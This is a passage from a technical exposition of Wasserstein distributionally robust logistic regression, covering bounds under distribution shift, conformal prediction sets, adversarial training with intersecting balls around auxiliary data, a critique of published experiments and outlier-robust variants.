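where C measures the complexity of the set of candidates.

The lowest test loss appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the earlier inequality with L in place of ‖β‖* and a sampling error of order 1/√N. The rate does not get worse with the number of features, but the constants are large. At N = 1,000 the factor 24/√N is 0.76, which is more than the log-loss of a model with zero weights, so the bound is informative only if C is small.

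For robust training with radius ε, the theorem replaces Lε₂ with two terms. The first is L max(0, ε₂ − ε), where max(0, ε₂ − ε) is the part of the shift that the ball does not cover. The second is how much the worst case over the ball raises the loss of β_S, the best weights for the source. For the log-loss with trusted labels, the second term is at most ε‖β_S‖*. When ε = ε₂, the first term is zero, so the shift adds at most ε₂‖β_S‖* to the bound for robust training, compared with Lε₂ for ordinary training.

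Much of this apparent advantage of robust training comes from the way L enters the comparison. L has to be large enough for the steepest model that training might have chosen. With plenty of data, ordinary training ends up close to β_S, and its guarantee is then also about ε₂‖β_S‖*. The real gain from robust training is that β_R has a lower worst-case loss than β_S, 0.500 against 0.545 in the table. The theorem doesn't reflect this gain because it bounds the loss of the robust solution by the worst-case loss of β_S.

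Li and colleagues give an example of the same point. The loss is |1 − bz| for a decision b between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in the source distribution. Ordinary training gives b = 1. The theorem's bound for ordinary training holds with equality for every test distribution, so the factor L cannot be improved in general. Robust training also gives b = 1 for every radius below 1. Its bound is never lower than the ordinary one, and it is higher when the radius exceeds the actual shift.

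In *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, Lee and Raginsky (2017) had instead used a ball of fixed radius around the source distribution and compared the trained model's worst-case loss over that ball with the lowest worst-case loss of any candidate model. If the ball contains the test distribution, a guarantee on the difference between these losses carries over to domain adaptation, where the labelled samples come from one population and the model will be used on another.

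*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) points out that the original bound grows without limit as the radius goes to zero. It also points out that a later version, which avoids this problem with a Lipschitz assumption, does not depend on the radius, so it fails to reduce to the usual bound for ordinary training when the radius is zero.

Neither fault has to affect regularised logistic regression. The worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε is the expected loss under the distribution at its centre plus ε‖β‖*, whether that distribution is the source or the sample. The penalty cancels when one worst-case loss is subtracted from the other, leaving only the ordinary sampling error for any radius.

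For more general losses, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) proves that the worst-case losses over two type-1 balls of equal radius differ by at most the loss's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the centres. This bound does not depend on the radius either, so a user who wants protection against a shift can keep the radius fixed as data arrive. The paper uses the result to analyse an algorithm that takes a single gradient step per new observation. The algorithm is guaranteed only the slow rate of roughly N^(−1/n) for more than two features, because the proof relies on the distance between the sample and the source. The paper also assumes a loss made of finitely many pieces that are concave in the data, which excludes the log-loss.

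### Choosing the radius when something is known about the shift

The training data contain no information about ε₂. Li and colleagues therefore compare two methods for cases where the shift is only partly known. One is a Wasserstein ball, and the other is robust satisficing, which sets a target for the average loss instead of a radius. If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, the ball has the better bound in their analysis, because the size can be used directly as the radius. If the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, satisficing can have the better bound.

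Their simulations concern stock ordering. In a problem with two products and 500 random shift directions, a ball with exactly the right radius generally did better than satisficing, but whether it beat ordinary training depended on the direction of the shift. In a second problem, with ten stores and rising demand, a ball whose radius overestimated ε₂ by assuming too large a rise did substantially worse than ordinary training when advance orders were cheap.

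For logistic regression with trusted labels, both methods look for weights with a small ‖β‖* and a small average log-loss. Varying the radius or the target produces the same set of solutions, so the methods differ only in which solution they select.

### Prediction sets: the shift as an added term

Another way to allow for a shift is to keep the classifier unchanged but predict a set of labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction does this with a score that measures how badly a label fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. The method computes the scores of the true labels on K calibration samples and uses them to choose a threshold. For a new input, it predicts every label whose score falls below that threshold. The aim is for this set to contain the true label, say, 90% of the time.

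The 90% quantile of K calibration scores is slightly too low to guarantee 90% coverage, because it ignores sampling error. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare two corrections in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Conformal prediction takes a higher quantile. With K = 1,000 and 90% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, one version takes the 93.4% quantile. The robust approach keeps the 90% quantile and adds a radius to its value. Both corrections are of order 1/√K, but the conformal guarantee needs only independent samples, while the guarantee for the radius requires bounded scores and a known positive lower bound on their density.

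If the shift changes the distribution of scores by at most s in type-∞ distance, meaning that no unit of mass moves by more than s, then adding s to the threshold is enough under either method. This is because any score that was below the old threshold and rises by at most s is below the new one. For a linear classifier with the log-loss as its score, if each feature vector moves by at most α and the labels don't change, no score changes by more than α‖β‖*, so s can be set to α‖β‖*.

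Real shifts often damage a few samples badly, which makes the type-∞ Wasserstein distance very large. Long and colleagues instead use the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which allows a share v of the probability mass to move anywhere and the rest to move by at most s. To set the threshold, they raise the quantile level by v and add s to the resulting quantile.

They tested these thresholds on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. They calibrated on 1,000 clean images with a coverage target of 90%. Without an allowance for the shift, coverage under noise was 87% at the lowest severity and 50% at the highest. With s = 0.002 and v = 0.02, the conformal method kept its guarantee at the two lowest severities for all three corruptions, and lost it gradually at higher severities.

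The researchers set those allowances after seeing the shifted data, choosing them so that one of the methods would just reach the target at the lowest severity. The test also showed a weakness of adding a radius to a bounded score. Under mild motion blur, the robust version's threshold exceeded 1 in 34% of trials, and the prediction set then contained all 1,000 classes. The conformal version's median set had about 7 classes.

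### Small samples and perturbed test data together

Adversarial training protects against one kind of shift, in which someone moves the features of each test sample by up to α to raise its loss. It does little against sampling error. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) combines adversarial training with the 2015 model by computing the loss after the worst perturbation of each sample, for every distribution in a type-1 Wasserstein ball.

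Write ‖β‖† for the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation, which may differ from the norm in the ground metric. The loss is then the one from adversarial training, log(1 + exp(−y β·x + α‖β‖†)). For a fixed β this is the log-loss moved sideways. It is still convex in the margin and its steepest slope is still 1, so the derivation of 2015 goes through unchanged. Training solves

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over β, λ and s_1, …, s_N

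subject to, for every sample i,

log(1 + exp(−m_i + α‖β‖†)) ≤ s_i,

log(1 + exp(m_i + α‖β‖†)) − λκ ≤ s_i,

and ‖β‖* ≤ λ.

The program is still convex and no larger than the original.

The samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1) show why one might combine adversarial training with a Wasserstein ball. With α = 0.1, adversarial training alone has no finite solution. Adding a ball of radius 0.1 with trusted labels gives β = log(8)/0.9 ≈ 2.3. This is slightly more than the 2.2 without perturbations, because reaching the same margins takes larger weights.

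### A second ball around auxiliary data

Often a second, related but imperfect data set is available, such as synthetic records, an older survey or data from another region. Suppose the source distribution lies within ε of the training data and within ε̂ of the auxiliary data. Selvi and colleagues train against the worst distribution in the intersection of these two balls. The intersection is smaller than either ball, so training can be less conservative without losing the guarantee. It is non-empty exactly when ε + ε̂ is at least the distance between the two data sets, which one can compute.

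Suppose we have the same two training samples, without perturbations and with trusted labels, and an auxiliary data set with samples (1.2, +1) and (−1.2, −1). The two data sets are 0.2 apart, and the ball around each has radius 0.2. With only the ball around the training data, training returns β = log 4 ≈ 1.4. A distribution in the intersection has to stay close to both data sets, which uses half of each radius and leaves 0.1 for changes that increase the loss. The worst-case loss is then the average log-loss over all four samples plus 0.1β, and training returns β ≈ 2.1. The predicted probability of the label +1 at x = 1 rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

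Here, adding the second ball amounts to pooling the data and halving the penalty. Earlier work on adversarial training mixed auxiliary samples into the training set with some weight. Selvi and colleagues show that such a mixture lies in the intersection of the two balls when the radii have the right ratio and their sum is large enough.

The intersection is harder to optimise over. With one ball, the adversary's best choice for each sample is to leave it alone or to move it without limit. With two, each point has a distance to a training sample i and to an auxiliary sample j, and the best point can lie away from both. The dual problem has a constraint for every pair of samples and each label:

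max over x of [loss(x) − λ‖x − x_i‖ − λ̂‖x − x̂_j‖] ≤ s_i + ŝ_j + the charge for any label flips.

Selvi and colleagues rewrite this as an adjustable robust optimisation problem, in which some decisions can depend on the adversary's choice. They state that the problem is NP-hard even with one sample in each data set.

This looks too pessimistic for the ℓ1 ground norm, which their experiments use. For a fixed β, the loss depends on x only through β·x, and the ℓ1 distance is a sum over features. So when the maximum is finite, some worst-case point takes each feature value from one of the two samples. One can find such a point by starting at the sample with the larger multiplier and switching features to the other sample's values wherever that lowers the margin, one at a time and largest weight first. Computing the objective at the start and after each switch takes at most n + 1 evaluations.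 As with categorical features, such a routine should let the ellipsoid method solve the exact problem to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time.

Their own solution is a convex approximation. For every pair of samples and each label, it splits the weight vector into two parts. One part multiplies the training sample's features, and its norm may not exceed λ. The other multiplies the auxiliary sample's features, and its norm may not exceed λ̂. Its optimal value is never below the exact worst-case loss, so the guarantee still holds. Putting all the weight on the training samples recovers the program with one ball, so the approximation can always ignore auxiliary data that do not help.

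The drawback is the size of the optimization problem. With 1,000 training images, 1,000 auxiliary images and 784 pixels per image, the splits alone require about 1.6 billion variables, so the image experiment below must have used some reduction of the problem.

### How far away the auxiliary data are

The guarantee requires ε̂ to be at least the distance between the source and auxiliary distributions plus an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks slowly, at the rate N^(−1/n). Selvi and colleagues name some cases in which that distance is known or limited. For example, when an organisation releases synthetic records to protect privacy, the method that generates them can fix the distance. Some synthetic data generators are also trained to minimise the Wasserstein distance to the real data.

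In other cases they recommend cross-validation, which is reasonable because the held-out samples come from the distribution on which the model has to perform well. But cross-validation cannot find ε₂ for a future shift, since held-out training data do not contain the shift.

They also remark that the method is not consistent, because ε̂ cannot fall below the true distance however large the auxiliary set becomes. This is right if the training set stays small. But if the training set also grows and ε goes to zero, the first ball shrinks to the source distribution, and so does the intersection.

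### The experiments

Selvi and colleagues tested five methods, choosing all parameters by fivefold cross-validation. On each of ten UCI data sets, they trained on 15% of the samples, tested on 40%, and used the remaining 45% to fit a generator that produced synthetic auxiliary data. In the image task, they trained a classifier on 1,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 auxiliary images from EMNIST, which adds digits written by high school students. The table gives test errors, and its first row is the average over the ten UCI data sets.

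| Task and perturbation | Plain | Adversarial | Adversarial with auxiliary data | One ball | Two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten UCI data sets, ℓ2, α = 0.05 | 23.2% | 21.7% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| MNIST, none | 1.55% | 1.55% | 1.19% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, α = 0.50 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.54% | 2.40% | 2.12% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, α = 0.03 | 100% | 2.60% | 2.38% | 2.20% | 1.95% |

The method with two balls had the lowest error on all ten data sets and on the images. Its lead over the method with one ball ranged from 0.02 percentage points on spam detection to 3.9 on heart scans. On unperturbed digits, the lead was 0.11 points, or about 15 images in a test set. Adversarial training alone was slightly worse than plain logistic regression on three of the ten data sets, even though the test data were perturbed, which is consistent with the claim that it overfits small samples.

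The comparison omits an obvious competitor, adversarial training with an ordinary norm penalty. The three methods without a Wasserstein ball have no penalty on the weights, and they were trained on very few samples. The researchers also deliberately excluded infinite κ from the search, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement from 21.7% to 17.8% a simple penalty would have delivered. The plain model's collapse on perturbed digits also means little, because plain logistic regression is a weak baseline on separable images.

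The comparison between the last two columns is fairer, but the method with two balls had more information because the generator was trained on three times as many real samples as the classifier.

The experiments provide only narrow evidence about distribution shift. The test samples came from the same source as the training samples, and the only change was a perturbation whose norm and size were known during training.

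### Which real shifts are small?

All these guarantees depend on a small ε₂, and the ground norm determines whether a shift counts as small. If 34 sensors all drift by 0.02, the distance is 0.02 under the ℓ∞ norm, 0.12 under the Euclidean norm and 0.68 under the ℓ1 norm.

A ball can also usefully cover only shifts up to a certain size. With balanced classes, training returns zero weights once the radius reaches a quarter of the distance between the class averages. If the positive samples all sit at 1 and the negative ones at −1, the limit is 0.5. Yet adding 0.5 to every feature value leaves all samples on the correct side of zero, so an ordinarily trained classifier would still make no mistakes. Training over the ball guards against the most harmful shift of a given size, while the actual shift may be nearly harmless.

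Many real shifts change the relation between features and labels rather than the features themselves, as when people with the same education and age are employed in one region and not in another. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two kinds of shift in case studies that predict employment from census data, because they call for different remedies. Reweighting the existing data can help when the mix of people has changed. When the labels have changed for the same features, the remedy may be adding a missing variable or collecting new data.

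In WhyShift, a collection of natural shifts in tabular data that Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong assembled in 2023, the most common kind of shift was a change in the labels given the features. A ball with finite κ can contain such shifts, since changing the labels of 10% of people moves the distribution by a distance of at most 0.1κ. But the adversary flips the labels of the clearest cases, while a real change is more likely to affect a particular region or occupation, so training against the adversary may not help much with the real change.

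There is still little evidence on how these models perform under natural shifts. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, although credit scoring and medical diagnosis rely on such data. The 2015, 2019 and 2024 experiments with linear models all drew training and test samples from the same source. A direct test would train a model on data from one hospital or year and test it on data from another, tuning ε without the test data, and compare the result with a well-tuned ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty.

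Measuring ε₂ does not solve the problem either. Even with unlabelled test data, sampling error dominates the measured distance between the test and training features. With 10 features, two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution lie far apart. The distance between features is also only a lower bound on the distance between labelled data, because it does not reflect changes in the labels.

Knowledge from outside the data, such as a sensor's specified accuracy or the change between earlier pairs of years, is a more promising basis for choosing ε₂. For example, a hospital with ten years of records can train on each year, test on the next and choose the radius that would have worked best. This is ordinary validation, and it assumes that the next shift will resemble the previous ones.

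### Contaminated training data

The training and test distributions can also differ because some training samples are wrong, and the model then has to work on clean test data.

Defenders of Wasserstein balls regard protection against corrupted training data as one of their uses. Chen and colleagues list vulnerability to such data among the weaknesses of ordinary training that the approach addresses. In their review, Long and colleagues credit Ruidi Chen and Ioannis Paschalidis with Wasserstein models that have guarantees against outliers.

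The claim is correct when the corruption is limited. If the corruption moves probability mass by an average distance c, the clean distribution is within Wasserstein distance c of the corrupted one, and the penalty only has to grow by c‖β‖*. For example, if 1% of the feature values are off by 5, c is 0.05.

Gross errors make c too large to be a useful radius. If the same 1% of the values are off by 100, c is 1, and training with a radius of 1 will often return zero weights. A smaller radius leaves the outliers in the average log-loss, where they still affect the weights. A sample's influence grows with the length of its feature vector, which has no limit. In the earlier example with a third sample at (10, −1), regularised logistic regression at ε = 0.1 returned a weight of the wrong sign. Robust training minimises the worst-case loss over distributions near the data, whereas handling outliers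 requires discounting some of the data.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee's *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) combines two kinds of error: small movements of the data, which a Wasserstein ball covers, and a share v of samples that may be arbitrarily wrong. The same researchers call these local and global corruptions in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024).

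Letting the adversary replace a share v of the mass without further restriction does not work for the log-loss. The adversary would discard the samples that the model fits well and keep the outliers, and every nonzero β would have an infinite worst-case loss, as with a total variation ball. The method therefore also needs an assumption about the distribution of the clean data.

Limiting the variance of the distributions the adversary can choose is enough to bound the effect of outliers. Suppose the score β·x has a standard deviation of at most σ under the clean distribution. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, any share v of the probability mass then contributes at most σ√v to the average deviation from the mean score. For v = 1%, that is at most 0.1σ, whether the recorded outliers were off by 10 or by 10,000. The adversary cannot choose a distribution that keeps extreme outliers, because it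 would violate the variance limit.

This approach requires choosing two more quantities, v and the variance limit, and the training data alone are not enough to determine either. A cluster of extreme values may come from a broken instrument or from the few patients with a rare condition, so a model that discards 1% of its data as errors could discard exactly those patients.
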